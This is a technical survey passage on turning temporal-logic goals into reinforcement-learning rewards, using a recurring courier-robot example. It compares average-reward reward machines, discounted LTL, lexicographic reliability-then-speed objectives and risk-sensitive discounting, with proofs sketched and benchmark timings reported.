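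Suppose some memoryless reward function were faithful here and paid $r$ for staying on the road. A car that visits the station once stays on the road forever afterwards, so its average reward is $r$. Every optimal policy would have to visit the station once, so $r$ would be the highest possible average. But a car that never visits the station also averages $r$, so it would be optimal too, although it violates the goal with certainty. The proof uses a single environment without randomness, so knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help the designer.

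"Exactly once" combines liveness, because the visit has no deadline, with safety, because a second visit cannot be undone. But Le and colleagues show that memoryless rewards also fail for goals that no finite stretch of steps can affect, such as visiting certain places infinitely often. In their second example, the agent chooses between a gamble and a patrol. The gamble leads with probability $p_1$ to a place where every step counts as a visit. On each step of the patrol, the agent stays at the start with probability $p_2$ and otherwise makes one visit and comes back.

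If both probabilities are 1, the gamble always succeeds and the patrol never makes a visit. A faithful reward must then give more per step in the good place than for staying at the start. Now let both probabilities fall slightly below 1. The patrol makes infinitely many visits with probability 1, so it is the only right choice, but it spends nearly all its time at the start and its average reward barely changes. The agent still prefers the gamble. With a reward of 1 per visit, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.99$, the gamble averages 0.9 and the patrol 0.0099. So the preference for frequent visits seen in *riskReward* affects every memoryless reward.

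A reward machine solves the petrol-station problem with three memory states, for no visits, one visit and more than one visit. It gives a reward of 1 per step in the middle state and 0 in the others. A car that visits the station exactly once therefore has an average reward of 1, while a car that never visits or visits more than once has an average of 0.

The time of the visit does not affect the average reward. A car that turns in at once and a car that first spends a million steps on the road both average 1. So does a car that turns in with probability one in a billion at each step, because it will eventually turn in with probability 1. The translation removes the pressure to hurry, but it ties leaving with waiting, as total reward does at $\gamma = 1$.

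### Paying for staying where success is certain

Le and colleagues generalise this machine to every omega-regular objective. They first assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The designer combines the environment with a deterministic Rabin automaton for the objective and looks for accepting end components. These are parts of the product MDP where the agent can stay forever and where, for at least one Rabin pair, there is a state that must recur and no state that must stop recurring.

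A reward of 1 for every step inside such a component would not be faithful. Suppose the agent can move back and forth between two cells or rest in the first, and the goal is to visit the second infinitely often. The two cells together form an accepting end component, so the agent would receive 1 per step even if it rested in the first cell forever.

They therefore use simple components, which allow only one action in each state. Every accepting end component contains a simple one, and the designer can find it by deleting surplus actions while keeping a path to an accepting state. An agent that follows the remaining actions visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1, so it can't rest in the wrong part. The machine then pays as follows:

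- It pays 1 on every step in a state that belongs to one of the chosen simple components.
- If the agent takes any other action there, it pays nothing from the next step onwards.
- It pays nothing in states outside these components.

Every run has an average reward of either 0 or 1, however rarely the accepting states recur within the component. In *riskReward*, the robot can stay in Cells 0 and 3 by moving back and forth, so the machine gives a reward of 1 on every step of the safe policy rather than every second step. A robot that gambles in Cell 0 averages 0 even if it wins. This is harsh, but it does no harm because Cell 0 already belongs to a component where success is certain.

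The machine also solves the two-by-two grid on which the 2014 method of Sadigh and colleagues failed. Each of the two acceptable cells forms its own component, so the robot earns 1 per step by staying in whichever one it reaches.

The proof that the translation is faithful uses two inequalities. First, the average reward of every policy $\pi$ is at most its satisfaction probability. Second, for every $\pi$ there is a policy $\pi'$ whose average reward is at least the satisfaction probability of $\pi$. The policy $\pi'$ follows $\pi$ until the run enters one of the components and then takes the prescribed actions. The highest average reward $R^*$ therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability, and a policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of $R^*$ satisfies the objective with probability at least $R^*-\varepsilon$.

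The translation is thus robust as well as faithful. The proof by Alur and colleagues that rules out robust reductions to discounted reward doesn't apply to limit averages, because they can jump when the transition probabilities change slightly. The slope has value 1 if the chance of crossing is positive and 0 otherwise, under both the limit average and the original goal.

### Learning which transitions exist

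If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records every transition that has occurred and determines the components from this record. The rewards stop after a wrong action, but a newly discovered transition can restart them. In the petrol station example, the record starts empty and the machine gives no reward. When the car first stays on the road after visiting the station, the machine records the loop as an accepting component and gives a reward of 1 on every later step.

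A component found in this way may be an illusion, because an action that has always led back into the component could still lead out of it. If the agent keeps repeating the action, every possible outcome will eventually occur with probability 1, and the record will include the exit. An illusion can therefore earn reward only for a finite time, which does not affect the limit average. Le and colleagues prove that the same two inequalities hold for this general machine under every policy and every set of transition probabilities.

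Keeping a record makes the machine much larger. A machine for known transitions needs only one state more than the automaton, or four for the petrol station, but a machine that keeps a record needs a memory state for every possible record. Two places, two actions and three automaton states give 24 possible transitions and more than 16 million possible records, or about 100 million memory states including the automaton's state and the payment flag. The car can reach only a few of these, because most of the transitions never occur, but the number of memory states grows exponentially with the size of the environment.

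Alur and colleagues proved that no faithful translation to average reward exists if the reward machine reads only the labels of the transitions. Le and colleagues point out that their own result doesn't contradict this, because their machine also reads the states and actions. On the patrol, the label is "not at the door" both when the robot is waiting at the start for its next chance to make a visit and when it is in a trap. No finite machine can determine from a long series of these labels whether another visit will come. A machine that also reads states can record that the start leads to the door and the door leads back, and keep giving reward while the robot waits.

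With a fixed discount factor, seeing the states would not be enough, because the impossibility theorem covers those reward machines too.

### Convergence in the limit

A faithful reward is useful only if an agent can learn from it. When Le and colleagues combine their machine with the environment, the result usually contains states that the agent cannot return to. In the petrol example, no action undoes a second visit. The existing average-reward algorithms with convergence proofs don't allow this, so they solve a sequence of discounted problems instead. In round $k$, an algorithm with a PAC guarantee looks for a policy whose discounted value is within $1/k$ of the optimum at

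$$\gamma_k = 1-\frac{1}{k},$$

and it may fail with probability at most $1/k^2$.

From some round onwards, every policy that the algorithm returns is exactly optimal, for two reasons. First, $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted value of a positional policy tends to its average reward as $\gamma$ approaches 1. There are finitely many deterministic positional policies, so some gap $\Delta$ separates the highest average reward from the next highest. Once $\gamma_k$ is close enough to 1 that all these scaled values are within $\Delta/4$ of their limits, and the error $1/k$ is also below $\Delta/4$, every successful round returns a policy with the highest average reward. Second, the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so only finitely many rounds fail, as in the method of Palasamudram and colleagues.

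Which round that is depends on the environment. Consider again the 20-step road that always leads to the door and the 5-step road that leads there with probability $p$. If $p = 0.9$, the safe road has the higher value from round 143 onwards. If $p = 0.999$, it does so only from about round 15,000, and if the risky road fails on one trip in a million, only from about round 15 million. In earlier rounds, solving the problem more accurately makes choosing the wrong road more likely.

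Later rounds also take more work. By Gaubert and colleagues' estimate, round 15,000 would take about a million times as much work as round 143, even without the stricter accuracy requirement. Le and colleagues suggest reusing the estimated transition probabilities from one round in the next, which should save some of this work. Their paper contains no experiments.

At any finite time, the agent has no guarantee that its current policy is optimal or even near-optimal, and it cannot tell whether the decisive round has passed. Limit-average rewards, like LTL objectives, have no PAC algorithm in general, so the learning time cannot be bounded without further knowledge of the environment. The theorem still covers worlds with a ravine, which most average-reward methods exclude.

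The discounted problems also favour leaving over waiting, which average reward values equally. Arriving one step later reduces the discounted value by $\gamma^T$, which is close to 1 in late rounds, while the permitted error is only $1/k$. Among equally reliable policies, the algorithm therefore returns one that is fastest on average. This promptness comes from the way the algorithm learns, so another algorithm that maximised the same average reward could return a slower policy.

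### Learning over a single lifetime

Kazemi and colleagues restrict both the goals and the environments so they can use a simpler algorithm. Most training methods return the agent to the start after each episode, but an industrial controller or a robot on permanent patrol may have to learn in one uninterrupted run. Kazemi and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from every state to every other with positive probability under some policy. An earlier version of the work, *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022), explains that without resets, the agent must be able to correct early mistakes.

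The goals must be absolute liveness properties, such as $\mathsf{F}d$ or $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$. A run that satisfies such a property still does so after any finite sequence is added to its front, so no early behaviour can ruin the goal by itself. The limit average also doesn't depend on what happens first.

But the product MDP may not be communicating even if the environment is. Suppose the goal is to end up in zone $A$ for good or outside it for good. The automaton guesses which of the two will happen, and after that it can't reach the states for the other outcome. An agent that guesses wrong during its only run would never recover.

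Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state. The robot stays where it is, and only its record of progress starts again. Their reward machine gives a reward of 1 for an accepting transition, a negative reward $c$ for a reset and 0 for everything else. The new product is communicating, because the robot can return to the initial state of the environment, reset the automaton, and go from there to any state reachable at the beginning. Resetting can't turn a failed run into a successful one, because if the robot satisfies the goal after its last reset, absolute liveness guarantees that the whole run satisfies it.

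The penalty has to be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. Suppose the goal is to stay in zone $A$ for good or to visit zone $B$ infinitely often, and the environment forces the agent out of $A$ after every eight steps. The agent can commit to staying in $A$, collect seven accepting transitions, leave and reset, in a cycle of ten steps. With a reset penalty of $c = -1$, it averages 0.6 per step. If it instead visits $B$ on every tenth step, it averages only 0.1, so it prefers to keep resetting. Visiting $B$ gives the higher average only if $c$ is below $-6$.

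In general, let $p_{\mathrm{reset}}$ be the lowest long-run frequency of resets among the positional policies that reset infinitely often. A policy that resets with frequency $p$ then has an average reward of at most

$$pc + (1-p) \le -p \quad\text{if } c \le -\frac{1}{p_{\mathrm{reset}}},$$

while a policy that stops resetting never averages less than 0. The threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so $c$ is one more parameter that the designer must adjust to the environment.

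The proof also covers only positional policies. With unlimited memory, an agent whose goal is to stay in zone $A$ could stay for one step, leave and reset, then stay for two steps, then three, and so on. The penalties become so rare that its average reward is still 1, although it never stays permanently. Le and colleagues' machine has neither limitation, but it is far larger.

For learning, Kazemi and colleagues use Differential Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $\bar r$ of the average reward alongside the estimates $Q$. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, it computes

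$$\delta = r-\bar r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

then adds $\alpha\delta$ to $Q(s,a)$ and $\eta\alpha\delta$ to $\bar r$, where $\alpha$ and $\eta$ set the speed of learning. Subtracting $\bar r$ keeps the estimates finite without a discount. It also makes every unrewarded step costly when $\bar r$ is positive, so here too the learning algorithm gives the agent a reason not to wait.

### The benchmarks

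Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on ten communicating environments, the largest of which has 2,592 states and a product with 15,426 states. They compared it with two discounted methods, the target-state scheme of Hahn and colleagues and the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues. Their implementation automatically triggers a reset whenever the automaton reaches a state from which it can take no further accepting transitions, so the agent doesn't spend time exploring such states.

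In the first comparison, no episodic resets returned the agents to the start of the environment. Each method trained on each benchmark with 200 random combinations of parameters, for 10 million steps per combination. On many benchmarks, every policy that the discounted methods learned satisfied the goal with probability 0. The average-reward method had at least one combination on every benchmark that led to a satisfaction probability of 1.

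One success in 200 is a modest standard, so this result shows that learning without resets is possible but is weaker evidence of how easy it is. The new method uses a different criterion and also adds a reset action for the automaton, so a discounted learner with the same reset action might also have recovered from wrong guesses.

In the second comparison, the discounted methods could use episodic resets but the average-reward method still could not. Kazemi and colleagues tuned all parameters by hand for speed and used a model checker to confirm that the learned policies were optimal. The table gives the training times in seconds, averaged over five runs.

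| Benchmark | States in product | Average reward, no episodic resets | Hahn and colleagues, with resets | Bozkurt and colleagues, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *adverse* | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| *frozenSmall* | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| *frozenLarge* | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 |
| *windy* | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| *windyStoch* | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| *grid5x5* | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
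| *ishift* | 29 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| *doublegrid* | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| *busyRingMC2* | 288 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| *busyRingMC4* | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The average-reward method was the fastest on three benchmarks and tied on one. On the two largest products it was slower than both other methods, and on *doublegrid* it took about five times as long as the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues. These results are respectable given that the agent had to recover from its own mistakes. The tuning confirmed that the penalty $c$ depends on the environment: $-1$ was enough on eight benchmarks, but *doublegrid* used $-2$ and *adverse* used $-150$. The 2026 paper also gives a construction for maximising a second reward among the policies that satisfy the goal.

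### Failure that cannot be undone

The courier's world is not communicating, because a robot in the ravine can't leave. The assumption therefore excludes the trap that made the short road dangerous. Kazemi and colleagues prove that, in a communicating environment, the best satisfaction probability for an absolute liveness goal is either 0 or 1. If the agent has any chance of reaching a place where it can satisfy the goal for good, it can keep trying until it gets there. A choice between delivering with probability 0.9 and delivering for certain can arise only if the agent gives up voluntarily.

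This also explains why a reward of 1 per accepting transition is acceptable here but fails in *riskReward*. The agent still prefers frequent visits, but it no longer has to accept a lower probability of success to get them.

Suppose a tow truck returns every fallen robot to the depot after $D$ steps, which makes a fall reversible. The short road takes 2 steps and fails on one trip in ten, so a robot that keeps using it needs an expected $E$ steps per delivery, where

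$$E = 2+0.1\,(D+E), \qquad\text{so}\qquad E = \frac{2+0.1D}{0.9}.$$

This is less than the 10 steps of the long road if $D$ is below 70. A robot with a regular round then maximises its average number of deliveries by taking the short road whenever the truck is quick enough. Both roads satisfy the goal with probability 1, and the fall only delays the robot.

The same calculation can mislead a designer who trains the robot in a simulator. If the simulator returns a fallen robot to the depot and the learning algorithm treats this as an ordinary transition, the robot learns as though it will be retrieved after every fall. When the reset is quick, it learns to take the short road, even though in the real world nobody may come to fetch it.

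Changing the goal to fit the method can also hide irreversible harm. Kazemi and colleagues note that any LTL goal $\varphi$ has a version $\mathsf{F}\varphi$, "eventually $\varphi$ holds", which is an absolute liveness property whenever $\varphi$ can be satisfied. For "never enter the ravine", this gives $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}\neg h$, which permits any finite number of falls. That may be acceptable for a robot learning to balance on a practice mat, but not if each fall could injure someone.

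They extend the method to weakly communicating environments, which may also contain states that the agent leaves for good under every policy, such as a loading bay that it can't re-enter. An environment with a ravine still doesn't qualify, since the robot can never leave the ravine. In weakly communicating environments, a run that satisfies the goal must also still satisfy it after any finite beginning is removed. This is true of $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$ but not of $\mathsf{F}d$, because the removed part may contain the only delivery.

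The construction of Le and colleagues still applies to worlds with a ravine, but their learning algorithm requires a simulator. A robot that learns over a single lifetime beside a real ravine can discover that the short road is dangerous only by driving along it, and it cannot keep learning after it falls.

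## Stating the wish for speed separately

Most designers want the courier to hurry at least a little. They can write this preference into the objective instead of leaving it to $\gamma$. The two roads to the customer show how these options differ. The safe road takes 20 steps and always leads to the door, while the risky one takes 5 steps and leads there with probability $p$. An agent with discounted reward takes the risky road if $p > \gamma^{15}$.

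### Deadlines

Any customer can understand the objective "arrive within $k$ steps". If $k$ is between 5 and 19, the robot takes the risky road even if that road succeeds only one time in a hundred. If $k$ is 20 or more, it takes the safe road for every $p < 1$. PAC algorithms also exist for such objectives.

The weakness of a deadline is its sharp cutoff. If the deadline is 20 steps, arrival at step 20 counts fully and arrival at step 21 doesn't count at all. The robot gains nothing by arriving at step 5 instead of step 20, and once it is late, it gains nothing by delivering at all. If an obstacle on the safe road would make it one step late, any shortcut with some chance of arriving in time becomes better than carrying on, however dangerous.

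A fixed horizon also removes distinctions between goals defined over endless runs. If every run stops after 100 steps, $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$ (keep returning to the door) and $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}d$ (eventually stay there) both mean that the robot is at the door on the last step.

### Discounted temporal logic

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, object that deadlines divide the future into finitely many zones, although there is no sharp line between near and far. In their logic, a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each run. "Or" takes the larger of two values and "not" subtracts a value from 1. A discounting function $\eta$ falls strictly towards 0, as $\lambda^i$ and $1/(i+1)$ do, and discounted "eventually" has the value

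$$[\![\mathsf{F}_\eta\varphi,\sigma]\!] = \sup_{i\ge 0}\;\eta(i)\,[\![\varphi,\sigma^i]\!],$$

where $\sigma^i$ is the run $\sigma$ from step $i$ onwards. Delivery after $T$ steps has the value $\eta(T)$, and a run without a delivery has the value 0. The ordinary operators remain available, so a formula can demand promptness in one place and leave another without a time preference.

Almagor and colleagues ask whether the value of a system's worst run reaches a chosen threshold. The threshold turns discounted "eventually" back into a deadline. With $\eta(i) = 0.99^i$, for example, a value of at least 0.5 means arrival within 68 steps. A finite automaton can therefore check the condition, and for exponential discounting the complexity is no higher than for ordinary LTL.

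Under this worst-run standard, the safe road beats the risky one for every $p < 1$ and every $\eta$, because the risky road has a run on which the robot never arrives. But the standard ignores probabilities. It gives the icy slope a value of 0, the same as the rotten plank, because the slope has a run on which the wheels spin forever, even though the robot eventually crosses it with probability 1.

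*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) instead averages over runs and discounts every temporal operator exponentially. The value of $\mathsf{F}_\lambda d$ is then $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^T]$, the same as for a discounted reward for arrival, so the formula makes the trade-off explicit but doesn't change it.

If all operators share one factor $\lambda$, a reward machine can reproduce the formula's value exactly as a discounted sum. Alur and colleagues build it piece by piece:

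- For "$p$ holds now", the machine pays $1-\lambda$ on every step forever if $p$ holds at the first step, and otherwise nothing. The total is 1 or 0.
- For "not $\varphi$", it replaces each reward $c$ by $(1-\lambda)-c$.
- For "next $\varphi$", it waits one unpaid step and then starts the machine for $\varphi$.
- For "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", it runs both machines and tracks the difference between their totals. After $n$ steps, neither can gain more than another $\lambda^n$, so once the gap is that large, the machine follows only the leader.
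- For "eventually $\varphi$", it treats every possible starting time as one option in a long "or", and drops options that can no longer win. This keeps its memory finite.

For $\mathsf{F}_\lambda d$, the machine pays $1-\lambda$ on every step from the arrival onwards, which adds up to $\lambda^T$.

An optimal policy may need infinite memory when the discount factors differ. Suppose a robot waits at the depot for a random time, charges for as long as it likes and then drives to the door. Its formula joins two goals with "and". The first is a long, early charge, with factor 0.9 for the delay before charging and 0.99 for the length. The second is a prompt arrival, with factor 0.99. The value of an "and" is the smaller of the two values, so the best charging time balances them. It is about 74 steps after a wait of 1 step, 127 after a wait of 10 and 203 after a wait of 20. The robot must therefore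 remember how long it waited, and no finite memory is enough because the wait has no upper limit.

Alur and colleagues compare four kinds of specification:

| Specification | Memory an optimal policy may need | Algorithm for a known MDP | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine with discounting | finite | exists | exists |
| LTL | finite | exists | impossible |
| Discounted LTL | infinite | open problem | exists |
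| Discounted LTL with one shared factor | finite | exists | exists |

Their PAC algorithm stops each run once later steps can change the value by at most the permitted error, which takes 459 steps for an error of 0.01 at $\lambda = 0.99$. The policy remembers all the labels up to that point. Even with a single yes-or-no label, there are up to $2^{459}$ possible label histories, so the algorithm proves that learning is possible but is impractical to run.

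Discounting the operators makes goals learnable, but the operators lose their ordinary meaning. Every formula that rewards a delivery also penalizes delay. At $\lambda = 0.99$, a robot that stays at the door for 1,000 steps and then leaves forever scores 0.99996 on discounted $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$, and a robot that never leaves scores 1. Contradictory instructions also become partly achievable. No run satisfies "Always stay at the depot and eventually leave it" in LTL, but a robot that leaves after 69 steps scores about 0.5 on the discounted version. Almagor and colleagues avoid this loss of meaning by keeping the ordinary operators, but their logic then contains all of LTL, including the goals that have no PAC algorithm.

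### Reliability first, speed second

Under a lexicographic objective, the agent first maximises the satisfaction probability and uses speed only to choose among the policies that achieve the maximum. Of the two roads, it takes the risky one only if $p = 1$. The chosen policy is therefore always optimal for $\mathsf{F}d$, and the robot still has an incentive to leave the depot.

*Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the second step can matter. In its version of the Frozen Lake game, a robot crosses slippery ice with holes in it. Storm, a standard model checker, returned a policy with the highest possible probability of reaching the target, but it took 345 steps on average. Another policy with the same success probability took 34. The first policy moved almost at random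 wherever there were no holes, because its objective did not penalize wandering.

Their method has two stages. Let $V(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching the target from state $s$. The first stage deletes every action $a$ for which

$$V(s) > \sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s').$$

The second stage minimises the expected number of steps with the remaining actions. Failed runs never reach the target, so the average covers only successful ones. The second stage also rules out waiting at the depot forever, which the first stage allows because waiting doesn't lower $V$.

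Planning researchers disagree about whether failed runs should count towards the cost. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* proposes the criterion "Min-Cost given Max-Prob", which counts the cost of a failed run up to the point of failure. Suppose two roads each succeed with probability 0.9 after 10 steps, but failures happen at step 1 on the first road and at step 10 on the second. Averaged over all runs, the first road takes 9.1 steps and the second takes 10, so failing early makes a road look better, even though both average 10 steps when they succeed. Counting failed runs makes sense if fuel is expensive, but it misrepresents a wish for prompt delivery.

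The same ordering works for several omega-regular objectives. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, extend their target-state method so that the reward for reaching the target depends on which objectives have recently made progress. They weight the objectives rather than compare the estimated probabilities in order, because even a tiny error in the first probability would outweigh every real difference in the second. The weights have to suit the environment. Suppose delivery has weight 1 and "arrive within 10 steps" has weight $w$. The safe road is then worth 1 and the risky one $p(1+w)$, so the agent chooses correctly only if $w$ is below $(1-p)/p$. That limit is 0.11 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.001 for $p = 0.999$.

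A single number cannot always represent a lexicographic order. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which policies choose randomly between actions, so both quantities vary continuously. If a function $f$ ranked all pairs $(a,b)$ correctly, the intervals from $f(a,0)$ to $f(a,1)$ would be disjoint for different values of $a$. Each interval would then contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are more real values of $a$ than rational numbers. Weights can work in a given finite MDP because it has only finitely many deterministic positional policies. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) instead keep the reward signals separate and prove that their learning algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies.

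A recurring goal sets no limit on the time between visits, so optimising a second objective can make the visits increasingly rare. Kazemi and colleagues maximise the satisfaction probability first and an average reward second. Suppose a courier must visit the door infinitely often but receives its second reward, 1 per step, only at a charging station. If it charges for $k$ steps between visits, it averages $k/(k+2)$, so charging for 198 steps brings it within 1% of the maximum. The best policy lets $k$ grow forever, which requires infinite memory. A designer who wants frequent visits therefore has to include that preference in the second reward.

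Kazemi and colleagues approximate this optimum with a reward machine that has two modes. In the first mode, the agent collects the second reward and, on each step, switches to the second mode with a small probability $\beta$. In the second mode, it receives a penalty on every step until it makes an accepting transition. If $\beta$ is small enough and the penalty for resets is large enough, the agent satisfies the goal with the highest possible probability and comes as close as desired to the best average reward.

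### A huge delay for a tiny gain

The standard objection to putting reliability first is that it places no limit on delay. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) gives the example of a person crossing a river above a waterfall. The person can walk upstream for up to 9,999 metres and then swim, with less danger the farther they walk, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. A lexicographic objective always requires the bridge. The paper proves that such an objective can require an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in the probability of success. If the courier robot's safe road took a million steps and the risky one failed once in a billion trips, the robot would still take the safe one.

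For $\mathsf{F}d$, this is the correct choice. Anyone who finds it absurd wants something other than $\mathsf{F}d$, namely a goal that allows some failure in return for speed. Freire and Delgado formulate such a goal by adding a fixed bonus $K$ for success to a bounded utility that falls with cost. If the utility for the courier is $\gamma^T$, a delivery after $T$ steps is worth $\gamma^T+K$ and a failed run is worth 0. The agent takes the risky road if

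$$p > \frac{\gamma^{20}+K}{\gamma^5+K}.$$

With $K = 0$, this is ordinary discounting. The table shows the failure probability that the agent accepts at $\gamma = 0.99$ as the safe road gets longer and the risky road stays at 5 steps.

| Steps saved | $K = 0$ | $K = 9$ | $K = 99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 6.1% | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 9.6% | 0.95% |

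With the bonus, the agent never accepts a probability of failure above $1/(1+K)$ when a route that is certain to succeed exists, however much time the risk could save. No $K$ makes the agent choose the most reliable policy in every environment, but a designer can set this limit on risk without knowing how long the roads are.

A more direct approach is to state the tolerance as a minimum success probability. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026) do this in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*. The user chooses the minimum, and their method then minimises the average cost of successful runs. With a minimum of 0.95, the robot takes the risky road if $p = 0.96$. If $p = 0.9$, it tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose a road, which gives a success probability of exactly 0.95 and an average of 12.9 steps per successful delivery.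 The agent uses the whole tolerance whenever that saves time. Setting the minimum to the best achievable probability restores the lexicographic objective.

Roche and colleagues prefer this to a penalty for failure because, with a moderate penalty, a slower and less reliable policy can have a lower average cost. In their example, a safe route always succeeds at a cost of 20. A risky route succeeds with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails early at a cost of 5 plus a penalty of 10. Its average cost is $0.4\times 25+0.6\times 15 = 19$, so an agent that minimises average cost takes the risky route.

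The best policy may depend on the cost so far. Suppose the robot can repeat a careful attempt that costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.1, or make one risky attempt that costs less, succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in the ravine. Making up to seven careful attempts, then the risky one if they all fail, succeeds with probability 0.81. A positional policy can't make this switch, because the robot is in the same state before every attempt. Roche and colleagues add the accumulated cost to the state, which requires whole-number costs and a fixed budget.

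### Discounted costs and safety constraints

A designer can also keep discounting only for the second objective. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, minimise discounted cost among the policies that reach a target with the highest possible probability. They show that there may be no best policy. Suppose waiting at the depot is free and driving to the door costs a toll of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that leaves with probability 0.1 at each step pays an expected discounted toll of 0.53. If it leaves with probability 0.001, it pays 0.0099. Both robots deliver with probability 1. Lowering the probability of leaving further always reduces the expected toll, but the toll reaches zero only if the robot never delivers, so no policy that delivers is best.

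The type of cost therefore matters. If every step before delivery costs 1, the discounted total is $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which grows with $T$, so the robot leaves at once. In the two-road example, the constraint makes it take the safe road for every $p < 1$. But it still prefers unpredictable arrival times among equally reliable roads, because minimising this expected cost is the same as maximising $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$.

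When no optimal policy exists, Savas and colleagues construct a near-optimal one. They delete the actions that lower the maximum probability of success and find a policy that minimises the discounted cost with the rest. They then give a small probability to each remaining action that this policy doesn't use, so that the agent can't wait forever.

A wish for speed can make collisions with pedestrians more likely, since the fastest of several equally reliable roads may lead through a crowd. The liveness goal doesn't forbid collisions, so the designer has to add a safety constraint and decide where it ranks. Hahn and colleagues show with an example that the order can change the outcome. A robot on a grid moves one or two cells at a time, at random, and has to keep visiting one of two pairs of cells without entering a dangerous one. If both step lengths are equally likely and the visits rank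 first, the robot keeps making them with probability 1 and stays out of danger with probability 0.75. If safety ranks first, it stays out of danger with probability 1 and keeps making the visits with probability 0.5.

Safety is easier than liveness to prioritise over reward. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues also maximise the probability of staying safe first and the average reward second. Deleting the suboptimal actions then leaves exactly the policies that are best for safety. For a reachability goal, the remaining actions also allow the robot to wait forever, which violates the goal even though no single step of waiting makes the goal less reachable.

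### Separating patience from caution

With one discount factor, a designer can't make the robot impatient and cautious at the same time. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use a discount function for the time preference and a separate risk measure for the attitude to uncertainty. One of their risk measures is the entropic risk of the discounted return $G$,

$$-\frac{1}{b}\,\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-bG}\bigr],$$

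which gives bad outcomes more weight as $b$ increases and approaches the ordinary expected value as $b$ tends to 0.

They illustrate the separation on an 8×8 grid. The agent starts in a corner, can move only up or right, and chooses one of six final cells on the diagonal. The first four numeric columns below describe the cells and the weight each discount function gives to a reward there. If a cell has two payoffs, they are equally likely.

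| Cell | Moves | Payoff | Weight, exponential ($0.8^t$) | Weight, hyperbolic ($1/(1+t)$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 or 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 4 | 70 or 0 | 0.512 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 6 | 40 or 10 | 0.328 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 0.210 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 10 | 70 or 20 | 0.134 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 12 | 40 or 30 | 0.086 | 0.083 |

Three attitudes to risk combined with the two discount functions lead to six different choices:

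| Attitude to risk | Exponential discounting | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | cell 2 | cell 1 |
| Averse, $b = 0.5$ | cell 3 | cell 5 |
| More averse, $b = 1.5$ | cell 4 | cell 6 |

Hyperbolic discounting penalises the first few steps more heavily and later steps less. This makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer, riskier cell, while both cautious agents choose a farther, safer one.

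On the courier's two roads with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 for arrival, entropic risk lowers the failure probability the agent accepts from 14.0% to 9.0% at $b = 1$ and 0.8% at $b = 5$. It can also reverse the agent's preference for unpredictable arrival times. Once $b$ is above about 1.2, the agent prefers the predictable 20-step road to the drawbridge road, which takes 5 or 35 steps with equal probability. But the accepted failure probability never reaches 0, so a designer who puts reliability first still needs a lexicographic objective or a constraint. Under entropic risk, the size of the reward also matters, because multiplying it by 5 has the same effect on the agent's choices as multiplying $b$ by 5.

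To follow such preferences consistently, the agent must track the time and the reward it has accumulated. Moghimi and colleagues prove that their method finds an optimal policy when the horizon is finite and known. For tasks without an end, they apply the chosen preferences up to a planning horizon and then switch to a risk-neutral policy with exponential discounting. After that point, a single $\gamma$ again sets the trade-off between time and risk.
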